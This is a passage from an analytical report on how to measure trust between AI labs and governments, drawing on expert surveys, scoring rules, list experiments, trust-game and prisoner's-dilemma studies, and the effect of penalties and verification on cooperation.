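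Respondents were much less keen on involving competitors than on outside audits. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, ranks the statements by average agreement, with outside audits third. Letting researchers from other labs scrutinise a powerful model before deployment came 48th, and notifying other labs before deployment came last. Yet few people opposed either idea. No statement drew disagreement from more than 16.2 per cent of those who answered it, and even the last-placed one averaged above the neutral point. Opinion on rival scrutiny was therefore divided mostly between people who supported it and people who did not feel strongly.

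The experts may have had reasons for this ranking other than distrust between labs. A rival's inspectors could copy trade secrets, and competition law could make the arrangement risky. The same experts ranked the sharing of security information between labs 20th, and none disagreed with it, so they did not object to every kind of contact. They were also judging what labs *should* do, so an expert could believe that OpenAI should let Anthropic's researchers examine its models and still be sure that it never will.

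*The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports a December 2022 survey of about 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts included 255 policymakers who had worked on security, trade or development under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term. No other survey described here comes as close to decision-makers, although many of these policymakers may have left office by the time they answered.

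The experiment concerned China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Every respondent read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, considered worries about it overstated. Some read nothing more, while others, chosen at random, also read one of three reasons for this view: China was waiving or restructuring African debts, the programme benefited everyone including the United States, or the United States invested in Africa too and criticism was a double standard. Debt relief was meant to be a costly signal, one too expensive for someone with bad intentions to imitate. Respondents then rated the threat to American interests from 0 to 6.

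Policymakers rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than think-tank researchers, academics or the public did. None of the three reasons reassured policymakers, and the appeal to fairness raised the rating among policymakers and the public by about 0.23 points. Debt relief lowered the rating by half a point among think-tank researchers, and the appeal to mutual gains lowered it by about half a point among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts.

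The finding about policymakers matters most here because they decide whether to accept another state's assurances, but it is only suggestive evidence for AI. The respondents learned of the debt relief from a Chinese minister's press conference, and a sceptical official could have doubted that it was happening. Lin and Ralston also compared many groups and several messages, so one or two of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

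### More recent surveys

In March and April 2025 the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. RAND then asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

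Sargent and colleagues treat "None of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean distrusting every option. Respondents also couldn't say that they wanted a company to run AI systems and a government agency to inspect them, which makes the question less useful for learning who people think should oversee AI. The answers do show a link between rivalry and trust. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms over "None of the above", but no more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

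Most registered voters also named no company in a May 2026 poll that asked which of eight they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Of the 1,566 polled, 59 per cent were unsure or chose "none", and Google led with 10 per cent (Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026)). Because the 59 per cent combines both answers, it doesn't show whether voters distrust the companies or haven't thought about them. Veleonis is a consultancy that advises clients on public opinion, so it has an interest in showing that trust is a problem.

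The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has a survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, whom the other surveys in this section miss. AIWI promises a report, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026. The report may not reveal much about trust between labs, because the questions cover employees' worries, the obstacles to raising them and how employers respond, and AIWI says it will not compare companies.

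Nobody running these surveys asked a serving lab head or minister how likely a specific rival was to keep a specific promise by a given date. Even surveys that include predictions tend to be broad. For example, Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports what foreign policy experts expect AI governance to look like by 2035.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

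If a question names an action and a date, the researcher can also reward accurate answers. Under a proper scoring rule, people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

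Suppose an official believes there is a 0.6 chance that a lab will meet its deadline. If she says 0.6, her loss will be (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the lab complies and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

If she says 0.8 to sound supportive, the two possible losses are 0.04 and 0.64, and she expects

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28.

Someone who thinks an event has probability p and reports q expects a loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the event seems to her. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

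Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and result, rather than its square, the official would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting her true belief of 0.6 and only 0.40 by reporting 1, so she would do best to claim certainty.

The incentive is weak, however. If a perfect forecast earns $100 and each 0.01 of loss costs $1, the official expects $76 for answering honestly and $72 for saying 0.8. An executive would give up $4 to keep a leak from showing that she doubts a business partner. Many officials could not accept the money anyway. A researcher might offer a donation to charity or a private ranking of forecasters, but these may matter even less to the respondent.

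People who dislike risk may also shift their answers towards 0.5, where the payment is the same whatever happens. The researcher can reduce this problem by making the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. Nobody should be paid to forecast an outcome they can influence, so Lab B's staff should not be paid to forecast whether Lab B keeps its word.

Honest answers can also be inaccurate, even under a proper scoring rule. Lin and Ralston cite research by Jeffrey Friedman in which statements that national security officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 58 per cent of the time. Those answers would get an average Brier score of about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50 per cent every time. A researcher who wants to use officials' estimates as forecasts should therefore check how accurate such people have been on earlier questions. To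 predict what the officials themselves will do, the researcher should still measure their beliefs, even overconfident ones, because officials will act on them.

### Questions with no result to check

Some survey questions ask for opinions that can't be checked against later events, such as whether a lab's staff think their rival's chief executive is honest. Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for questions like this. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

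If 40 per cent of staff say they distrust the rival but the typical prediction was 25 per cent, someone who said "distrust" scores the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.25, or 0.47, while someone who said "trust" scores the logarithm of 0.60/0.75, or −0.22. Honest answers tend to score higher because people use their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An employee who distrusts the rival will usually expect distrust to be more common than her colleagues predict, so she expects "distrust" to be the higher-scoring answer.

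Prelec's proof assumes a large group who share the same background beliefs and expect one another to be honest. A lab's senior leadership might be twelve people, so a single answer would change the result by 8 percentage points. If they expect one another to repeat the company's position, the proof no longer applies. Few respondents will follow the mathematics, so most have to take the researcher's word that honest answers score best.

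A list experiment protects respondents by never asking whether they agree with a particular statement. The researcher randomly divides them into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked in more than one country", and reports only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I do not expect Lab B to keep its promise", and also reports only the total. If the groups average 2.1 and 2.4, the difference suggests that 30 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

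This protection makes the estimate very imprecise. With 50 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the 95 per cent confidence interval around that 30 per cent would run from below zero to 69 per cent. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way takes about 800 people in each group. A list experiment might work for the combined staff of several labs, but not for an AI safety institute or a negotiating team. It also doesn't estimate any individual's answer, so a researcher cannot check whether the people who distrusted Lab B later behaved differently.

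### Vignettes and public statements

Lin and Ralston's messages from Wang Yi are vignettes, short invented or adapted scenarios that differ between respondents in one respect. The same method would suit AI agreements. A researcher could tell half of a group of officials that a Chinese lab has announced a pause in training, and the other half that an outside inspector has confirmed the pause. Both halves would estimate the chance that the pause will last three months. The difference between their estimates would show how much trust the inspection adds. But the officials would be reacting to a story, whereas a real inspection report would reach them along with intelligence briefings, press coverage and their colleagues' opinions.

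When leaders refuse to fill in questionnaires, researchers must rely on what they say in interviews and speeches. A researcher should choose the period and outlets in advance, then collect every passage in which the leader discusses the other party. For each passage, two people who do not know how the commitment turned out then record whom the leader is talking about, what action is at issue, and whether the leader is confident, doubtful or willing to cooperate only on some condition. They should also note the audience, since a chief executive may say one thing to legislators and another to employees.

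Collecting everything matters because public interviews are a biased sample. The non-profit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's acknowledgement that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed tended to have something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the lab pays her. Coding can't remove these biases, because it gives a consistent record only of what people chose to say in public, which may differ from what they believe.

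### A questionnaire for lab and government staff

The White House Accord makes better questions possible because its minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The questions below are for people at labs and in government who can answer before then. Company B stands for one of the six signatories, but not the respondent's employer. Respondents should see the scoring sheet's test for whether the standards are in force.

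1. What is the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that Company B will have minimum internal standards in force by 31 January 2027?
2. If Company B seriously tries to meet that deadline, what is the chance that it will succeed?
3. Suppose that before 30 June 2027 an outside auditor finds a serious fault in a model that Company B is about to release. What is the chance that the company will delay the release until it has fixed the fault?
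4. *For lab staff:* Suppose your employer has made the same promise and cannot see whether Company B is keeping it. What is the lowest chance of Company B keeping it at which you would advise your employer to do so too? *For government staff:* What is the lowest chance of Company B keeping its promise at which you would advise ministers to rely on it instead of passing a law? *Both may also answer "at any chance" or "at no chance".*
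5. Out of 100 colleagues who do work like yours, how many would answer 50 per cent or more to question 1?

Researchers can use the first two answers together to separate motives from competence. If the company cannot meet the deadline without trying, the chance that it complies equals the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A respondent who answers 60 and 80 per cent therefore implies a 75 per cent chance that the company will try. If the first answer is higher than the second, the respondent has probably misread one of the questions.

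Question 1 asks about writing down some standards, which takes little effort, so most people may give a high figure whatever they think of the company. Question 3 asks about a promise that would be expensive to keep. The researcher should discard question 3 for any company whose auditor reports no such fault. Question 4 asks for the trust threshold directly. A lab employee who answers "at no chance" may see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Question 5 collects the kind of prediction that the Bayesian truth serum requires, and can also show when people are repeating an official line.

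### How the answers can mislead

Small numbers are the most obvious problem. If ten people at a lab answer question 1 and one changes her answer from 20 to 90 per cent, the average rises by 7 points. There are also only six companies to make predictions about. If all six comply, nobody could show that even a perfect measure of trust had predicted anything, because there would be no failures to compare with the successes. A few organisations can also dominate what looks like a broad sample. Of the 33 respondents Schuett and colleagues name, eleven gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. The 18 unnamed respondents may have balanced this, but outsiders cannot tell.

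People in small groups are easy to identify, so Zhang and colleagues withheld their individual-level data, and Schuett and colleagues withheld demographic details and written answers. This protects respondents but stops anyone else from checking who drove the results. AIWI also has to make sure that its anonymous respondents really work at a lab, so its survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Its website promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which could put off the most cautious employees. People who fear being identified tend to skip questions about their job or their employer's rivals, or to stop partway through. Researchers should put questions about employer and role last, and report how many people skipped each question.

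Different signs suggest that respondents are repeating their organisation's official line. Their answers may be nearly identical, use the same phrases as a press release, or all change in the week after the chief executive gives a speech. Staff may also expect their colleagues to be more doubtful than those colleagues claim to be. If 90 per cent of a lab's respondents give Company B at least an even chance, but on average they predict that only 60 per cent of colleagues will, some of them are probably not saying what they think. To test this, the researcher could tell a random half of respondents that their employer will see the combined results, then check whether that half reports more trust.

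Non-response can matter more than the answers themselves. In the GovAI survey, 98 per cent agreement means that about 50 of 51 respondents agreed. If none of the 41 people who did not reply agreed, the true figure for all 92 would be 54 per cent, and if they all agreed it would be 99 per cent. The same calculation is almost useless for the survey of machine-learning researchers, which had a 17 per cent response rate, because their average rating of 1.98 for the European Union could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.8 if everyone had replied. Such extremes are unlikely, and comparing respondents with non-respondents can give further reason to doubt them. Zhang and colleagues looked up 446 people who had not replied and found that 68 per cent worked in universities, compared with 80 per cent of respondents. They saw no evidence of a worrying bias, but they could compare only careers, not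 opinions.

Organisations can also decline to answer. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond to a survey that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent to nine companies (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Because two of these four are Chinese, the survey is weak evidence for comparing China with the United States. A company may not respond because it distrusts the people asking, because its legal department is cautious or because it isn't interested, so researchers should not score a missing response as any particular level of trust.

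Problems of wording are easier to detect. RAND could have asked half its respondents who should "manage and operate" advanced AI and the other half who should "oversee" it. A large difference between the halves would have shown that the choice of verb strongly affected the answers. When there are only a few dozen lab executives or officials to ask, splitting the sample leaves too few answers in each half. It is then better to try the questions on former staff first, ask them what they thought each one meant, and rewrite any that they understood in different ways.

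## Testing whether stated trust predicts behaviour

To test whether people act on the trust they report, researchers ask them how far they trust others and then give them a choice in which misplaced trust costs them money. Most participants have been students or ordinary householders, and the sums have been small, so the results need some adjustment before anyone applies them to an AI lab or a government ministry.

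### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the game that most of these researchers use. Two strangers, a sender and a receiver, get $10 each. The sender can send the receiver any part of her $10, and the experimenter triples it. The receiver then decides how much to send back, and the game ends.

Suppose she sends $6. The receiver gets $18, which brings him to $28. If he returns $9, she finishes with $13 and he finishes with $19, so both have gained. If he returns nothing, she finishes with $4. When the sender sends x and the receiver returns y, she finishes with 10 − x + y dollars and he finishes with 10 + 3x − y.

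The receiver always has more money if he returns nothing. A sender who expects him to care only about money will therefore send nothing, and both will keep their $10, although they could have had $40 to share. The amount she sends measures behavioural trust, and the share he returns measures his trustworthiness. Berg and colleagues ruled out reputation, contracts and threats of punishment so that none of these could explain why people sent money. A lab that gives a government institute an unreleased model is in a similar position to the sender, except that it can complain publicly or refuse next time.

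Thirty of the 32 senders sent something, and the average was $5.16, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) points out that they lost a little on average. In later experiments, senders have tended roughly to break even. People may therefore send money for reasons other than expected profit, such as generosity or enjoyment of a gamble. This complicates any comparison between survey answers and play, because a survey question could measure trust accurately and still miss the part of sending that has nothing to do with trust.

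### Survey answers against play

In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates and had 196 of them play a game for money three to four weeks later. Senders had $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever they sent to a partner. The survey included the question social scientists have used for decades, whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful". Senders who chose the trusting answer sent only 22 cents more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

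That result is weaker evidence against surveys than it looks. The study had 96 senders, and 71 per cent of them sent the full $15, which left little variation to predict. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $1.80 less to about $2.25 more. The top of that range corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.25. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at zero a straight-line prediction from one measure to the other is no better than guessing the average.) The study therefore rules out a strong relationship between the standard question and sending, but not a modest one.

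The same question was better at predicting what receivers did. Glaeser and colleagues combined it with two others, about whether people are fair and whether they are helpful, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.34 with the money a receiver gave back. People who said they trusted others tended to be more trustworthy themselves. One explanation is that people judge others by themselves, so a student who would return the money assumes that most others would too.

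If lab executives reason in the same way, a chief executive who insists that every rival would cheat may be revealing something about his own company. That inference is risky, because executives know far more about their rivals than students know about "most people". In the Harvard study, people's answers when asked directly whether they were trustworthy had no reliable relationship with the money they returned. The reason, according to *Measuring people's trust* (Ermisch et al., 2009), is that everyone would say yes.

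Two kinds of question did predict how much people sent. Students who rejected the statement that you can't trust strangers any more sent $2.21 more than those who accepted it, but only when their partners were strangers. With a dozen attitude measures in the survey, one or two might have reached significance by chance, but the restriction to strangers makes that less likely. Answers about past conduct (how often students lent money or possessions, or left their door unlocked) had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount they sent. For a lab, the equivalent would be asking which outsiders it has already given access to its models, instead of whether it believes in openness.

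Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2003), in *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, took a similar game outside universities by including it in a representative survey of people in Germany. Each player had 10 euros, and the experimenters doubled transfers in both directions. Several survey questions about trust predicted how much first movers sent. Charles Bellemare and Sabine Kröger reported a similar result for Dutch households in 2007. In both countries, the questions that predicted sending did not predict trustworthiness, the reverse of the Harvard result.

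The studies in Germany and the Netherlands are better guides to the general population than the Harvard study of undergraduates. They don't simply overturn its result, though, because the survey measures that best predicted behaviour in them were not the standard question about whether most people can be trusted. The choice of question therefore seems to matter as much as the choice of participants. Weber, McEvily and Radzevick note that the few studies comparing attitudes with behaviour have generally found little relationship between them.

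*Understanding Trust*, by Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, partly explains the disagreement. The researchers had 502 MBA students at the University of Chicago play a game in which one player could send another up to $50, and the researchers tripled whatever was sent. They also asked each sender how much she expected to get back for every amount she might send, and paid her for accurate guesses. In separate games, they measured her willingness to take risks and to help others.

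Students who gave the trusting answer to the standard question sent about $2.50 more, on an average of $18.82. That difference was only marginally significant, and it fell to $1.59 once Sapienza and colleagues controlled for what each sender expected to get back. The general question seems to predict sending because it captures part of that expectation. Asking senders directly what they expected predicted the amount better. Adding their answers to a model that already included the general question, risk tolerance and willingness to help raised the share of variation explained from 7 to 15 per cent.

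This supports asking executives how likely a named company is to take a specific action, as in the questionnaire for the White House Accord. But the answers may have limited predictive power, because 85 per cent of the variation remained unexplained even when everyone faced the same simple choice. The expectation also mattered only for transfers of $20 or more. A sender who gives away $10 of her $50 still has more than the receiver if he returns nothing, so the gift may be charity. Small gestures between labs may similarly reveal little about trust.

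### Trust and cooperation across 212 results

In the trust game, only the sender has to trust. Two labs that have made the same promise are closer to players in a prisoner's dilemma, because each has to decide what to do without knowing what the other has done. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 results from experiments in 28 countries between 1960 and 2011. All the experiments used games with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, though some had more than two players.

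Some of the experiments asked players whether they expected their partners in that game to cooperate. Others used questionnaires about trust in people generally. After averaging results that came from the same study, the meta-analysis produced these figures:

| Measure of trust | Results combined | Correlation with cooperation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation about partners, all games | 142 | 0.58 | 34% |
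| Expectation, stronger conflict of interest | 31 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Expectation, weaker conflict of interest | 18 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Expectation, individuals playing individuals | 122 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Expectation, groups playing groups | 20 | 0.43 | 18% |
| General trust in people | 60 | 0.26 | 7% |

The last column is the correlation squared, which is the share of the variation in cooperation that a straight-line prediction from trust accounts for. If half the players expect cooperation and half cooperate, a correlation of 0.58 means that 79 per cent of those who expect cooperation cooperate themselves, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. With a correlation of 0.26 the figures are 63 and 37 per cent, so knowing whether someone trusts people in general predicts their cooperation only a little better than a coin toss.

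Individual experiments varied widely around these averages. A new experiment on expectations could plausibly find a correlation with cooperation anywhere from about zero to nearly one. The largest of the experiments on general trust, with 782 people in Russia, found a correlation of only 0.10. Results also differed by country, with a correlation between expectations and cooperation of 0.75 in British experiments and 0.48 in American ones.

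Balliet and Van Lange measured conflict of interest with an index based on the four payoffs from the example of the two labs:

(R − P) / (T − S).

The numerator is what each player gains when both switch from defecting to cooperating. The denominator is the difference between the payoff for cheating a cooperator and the payoff for cooperating and being cheated. A low index means that cheating is tempting and cooperation adds little. In the table above, stronger conflict means an index of 0.33 and weaker conflict means 0.50. The labs' prisoner's dilemma, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 2, has an index of 0.4, which is between the two.

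Trust still predicted cooperation better under stronger conflict when the researchers controlled for features such as the year of the study and the size of the group. They suggest that when people have little to gain by cheating, they cooperate for other reasons, such as wanting to look good, and hardly need to trust anyone. Trust should therefore be a weaker predictor of whether a company keeps promises that suit it anyway, such as the White House commitment to report on its models' abilities, than of whether it keeps promises that go against its interests. This pattern must have a limit, since a big enough temptation would make everyone defect and leave no differences in behaviour for trust to predict.

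### Why trust matters in games where it shouldn't

These results pose a problem for the theory. A player who cares only about money should defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, however much she trusts her partner. Yet the correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.58 whether the game was played once or repeatedly.

The most likely reason is that many people care about more than the money. Sapienza and colleagues also put their MBA students in groups of eight and gave each student $50 to keep or put into a common pot. Every $50 in the pot paid $15 to each member of the group, so a contributor lost $35 while the group as a whole gained $70. The researchers asked each student whether she would contribute for every possible number of other contributors. About 47 per cent said they would never contribute, and another 49 per cent said they would once enough others did.

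For people who would never contribute, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and trust is irrelevant. For the 49 per cent, it works like an assurance game even though the monetary payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, because exploiting people who have contributed feels bad enough to outweigh the gain. A survey that mixes the two types will find a moderate relationship between trust and cooperation, even if trust fully determines whether half the respondents cooperate and has no effect on the rest. It would therefore help to know which type a lab is before asking how far it trusts its rivals. The questionnaire's item on trust thresholds is meant to identify the type.

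Companies may contain fewer conditional cooperators than business schools do. A director who feels bad about letting down a rival still has a legal duty to her own company, and investors can replace her. But a lab that breaks a promise may lose some of its researchers, which would discourage it much as guilt would. A payoff table based only on revenue omits both considerations.

### Which way the cause runs

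A correlation between trust and cooperation doesn't show that one produces the other. People who have decided to cooperate may assume that others think the same way, while those who have decided to cheat may tell the researcher that everybody cheats. A cooperative character may also produce both the trust and the cooperation.

Players justifying their choices afterwards cannot account for much of the correlation between their stated expectations and their choices. In 34 of the results Balliet and Van Lange combined, researchers asked about expectations before the player chose, and the correlation was 0.58. In the 70 results where they asked afterwards, it was 0.55. But a player can decide before she is asked, so the order of the questions doesn't rule out that she fits her stated expectations to her decision.

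Character explains some of the relationship between trust and cooperation. Pletzer et al. (2018) examined social motives, meaning how much weight people give to others' outcomes compared with their own. People with generous motives expect more cooperation from others, which partly explains why they cooperate more. Selfish players also cooperated more when they expected their partners to, so generosity does not explain the whole relationship.

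To establish cause, a researcher has to change people's beliefs without changing anything else about them. Miguel Costa-Gomes, Steffen Huck and Georg Weizsäcker did this with the trust game in 2014. They randomly adjusted the amounts that receivers returned and told senders about the adjustment. Because the adjustment was random, senders who heard good news were no kinder or bolder on average than those who heard bad news, so any difference in what the two groups sent must have come from the news.

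The effect of beliefs on sending is estimated by dividing the difference in sending by the difference in belief. If, hypothetically, good news made senders expect $2 more and send $1 more, each extra dollar of expected return would raise sending by 50 cents. The experiment found a significant effect of beliefs on sending. The method assumes that the news affects sending only by changing what senders expect to get back, which is reasonable for a mechanical adjustment but would be harder to defend for news about a real company. For example, a report that a rival has hired more safety staff might also embarrass a lab into doing the same.

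Someone forecasting whether a lab will keep its promise can use any measure that correlates with the outcome, even if it doesn't reflect a cause. But a diplomat who hopes to produce cooperation by building trust needs trust to cause cooperation. The Costa-Gomes experiment offers some evidence that it does, at least among individuals.

### Talking and promising

Negotiators usually try to change expectations by talking. In 1995 David Sally combined the results of social dilemma experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that players cooperated much more when they could discuss the game first, even though nothing they said was binding. But discussion can also make people more optimistic, make them like each other or make them feel obliged, so the effect does not prove that trust alone was responsible.

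Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied promises in 2006, using a trust game in which the second player could send the first a written message before either of them chose. Messages made first players more willing to trust and second players more likely to honour that trust, especially when the message contained a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg argued that people feel guilty about disappointing what they believe others expect of them, and that a promise raises this expectation, so breaking it causes more guilt. Others think that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects.

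The Harvard experiment had a less encouraging result. Glaeser and colleagues let half of the receivers tick a box promising to return at least as much as the sender had sent, and 46 of those 47 receivers ticked it. Senders sent no more than they did without the promise, and receivers returned no more on average. But 68 per cent of the receivers who could promise returned exactly what the sender had sent, compared with 48 per cent of the others. Fewer of them cheated, but fewer also returned more than they had to.

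The two findings are compatible if it matters who writes the promise. A person who writes her own message has chosen to commit herself, but nearly everybody will tick a box, so a ticked box doesn't help distinguish trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones. Signing the White House Accord was closer to ticking a box, because all six companies signed the same one-page text. A company that volunteered a more demanding promise in its own words would tell its rivals more. The Harvard result also suggests that an agreed minimum can become a target, so that labs settle for what everyone signed when they would otherwise have done more.

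### Penalties and verification

Penalties change how much trust is necessary. Return to the assurance game between two labs, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2. Suppose that a lab which breaks the agreement now expects to lose k, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that an inspector catches the breach. Both payoffs for defecting fall by k, so T becomes 3 − k and P becomes 2 − k. Putting these into the threshold formula gives

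p* = (2 − k) / 3.

With no penalty, a lab does better by cooperating only if it is more than 2/3 confident that its rival will cooperate too. This threshold drops to 1/3 when the expected penalty, k, is 1. It reaches zero when k is 2, so even a lab with almost no confidence in its rival does better by cooperating. A penalty of 4 imposed on half of all breaches has the same effect as a penalty of 2 imposed on every breach. Inspections don't raise k unless the breaches they find have consequences. This is a weakness of the Accord, which has no formal penalties, although a company could still lose customers over an unfavourable auditor's report.

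A penalty also changes how well a survey of trust predicts behaviour. Suppose several labs put the chance of a rival complying at between 40 and 60 per cent, and the penalty doesn't change these estimates. With no penalty, all the labs defect, however much they trust their rivals. At k = 0.5 the threshold is one-half, so the more trusting labs cooperate, the others defect, and the survey perfectly predicts which labs do which. At k = 1 the penalty has pushed the threshold below every lab's estimate, so they all cooperate and differences in trust again have no effect. A researcher who studies only a strictly enforced agreement might therefore wrongly conclude that trust is unimportant.

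In the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 5, an expected penalty k for defecting can make trust matter when it previously did not. If k is below 1, a lab prefers to defect even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. If k is between 1 and 2, the game becomes an assurance game with a trust threshold of 2 − k, so a lab facing an expected penalty of 1.5 needs to be 50 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate. If k is above 2, the lab cooperates at any level of trust. Knowing how much the labs trust each other therefore helps predict their behaviour only when k is between 1 and 2.

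In practice the estimates would change, because each lab knows that its rival faces the penalty too. Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiments suggest that sanctions can substitute for trust. Without punishment, people who distrusted others contributed less to a common fund than trusting people, but they paid more towards a system for punishing those who gave least. Distrustful governments might likewise be the most willing to pay for inspections. In that case, support for verification would be a sign of low trust, and observers could mistake it for goodwill.

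In a 2006 study, Laetitia Mulder and colleagues had some groups play with a penalty for defecting and then removed it. Players who had experienced the penalty trusted the others in their group less than players who had never had one, and where trust had been high to begin with, they also cooperated less. They apparently concluded that the others had cooperated because of the penalty.

These experiments concern a lab's belief that its rival will comply and its belief that the rival wants to. A penalty can strengthen the first belief and weaken the second. While enforcement lasts, confidence in the rival's compliance better predicts what the lab will do, but confidence in the rival's motives becomes important if a new government repeals the penalty or inspectors lose access. A researcher can separate the two beliefs by asking each respondent how likely the rival is to comply with the present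 rules, and how likely it would be to still comply a year after they ended.

Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, studied the question at the country level. They found that letting players punish one another raised cooperation more in high-trust societies, the opposite of what we would expect if punishment replaced trust. A possible reason is that punishment works only if people use it against cheats, and players in a high-trust society can rely on one another to do so. In some societies, players also punish those who contribute the most.

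This is consistent with Yamagishi, who compared individuals within a single society. It suggests that a sanction requires some trust in whoever imposes it. The United States and China would each have to believe that an inspectorate would punish breaches by either country equally readily. Eighteen societies are a small sample, though, and they differ in many ways besides trust. An international inspectorate would also differ from a group of players who can fine each other.

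### From students to companies and states

The only direct evidence on organisations in the meta-analysis comes from the 20 results in which groups played against groups. Expectations and cooperation had a correlation of 0.43 in these results, compared with 0.60 for individuals, so expectations explained half as much of the variance. The difference became less certain after Balliet and Van Lange controlled for other features of the studies. They mention the suggestion that facing another group makes people think about winning, so trust has less effect on what they do. Tamar Kugler and colleagues had small groups play the trust game in 2007, and found them less trusting than individuals but just as trustworthy.

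The correlation between stated trust and cooperation is probably lower than 0.43 for AI labs. In most of the experiments, the same person stated an expectation and made the choice within a few minutes. A survey at a lab would collect opinions months before the decision, from staff who may have no say in it. The experiments also gave every player the same payoffs and told everyone what they were, whereas labs have different payoffs and can only guess at one another's. The temptation to cheat is stronger at a lab, which might raise the correlation, but probably not enough to offset these other differences.

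In 2004 Ernst Fehr and John List reported a trust game in which chief executives in Costa Rica, playing with one another, sent more money than students did and also returned more. Experienced decision-makers therefore do not necessarily behave more ruthlessly than students. In one version, the sender could threaten to fine a receiver who returned too little. Among both executives and students, receivers returned less when threatened. Receivers returned more when the sender could have made the threat but chose not to than when the sender never had the option.

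The executives were risking only their own winnings, had no board or shareholders to answer to, and faced a fine small enough to ignore. A penalty large enough to bring the threshold to zero might work however insulting it was. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people who run companies will respond to threats only by calculating. It also suggests that a government could gain something by having the power to penalise labs and visibly not using it, although a lab might equally conclude that the government would never use it.

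Nationality also affected play at Harvard. Receivers returned a share about 17 percentage points lower when the sender came from another country, but senders sent almost as much to foreigners as to compatriots. Glaeser and colleagues could not tell whether senders failed to foresee the lower returns or were reluctant to act on that expectation. A student's partiality is very different from a policy that a state adopts towards a rival after months of debate. But the result shows that trustworthiness can fall while trust stays the same, and a survey of the trusting side alone would miss this.

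Few researchers have tracked what trust game players do later, outside the laboratory. In a 2005 study, Dean Karlan had members of a lending programme in Peru play the game, then tracked their loan repayments for up to a year. Players who had returned more of the money sent to them were less likely to default. Sending more money did not indicate a reliable borrower, and Karlan concluded that it partly reflected a liking for risk. The useful evidence was how people had acted when someone trusted them. For an AI lab, that would be its record of protecting models and secrets and keeping promises when others relied on it to do so.

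## Judging what one side says about a rival's intentions

A lab's past behavior when others relied on it is useful evidence, but arguments about AI agreements often rest on one party's account of what its rival wants. For example, a chief executive might say that a competitor will never slow down, or a minister might say that a foreign government is determined to dominate. Such statements tend to mix what the rival can do, what it intends to do, and what the speaker wants the audience to believe.

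Suppose the head of Lab A tells a legislator that Lab B is about to release a dangerous model. Lab B may have such a model but no plan to release it. The head of Lab A may know this, and hope that the legislator will drop a bill that would delay A's own product. Counting B's chips and engineers helps show what it can do, but its internal plans and past choices are better evidence of what it intends. To learn why the head of Lab A made the claim, one would look at who was listening, what they were about to decide, and what the speaker says elsewhere.

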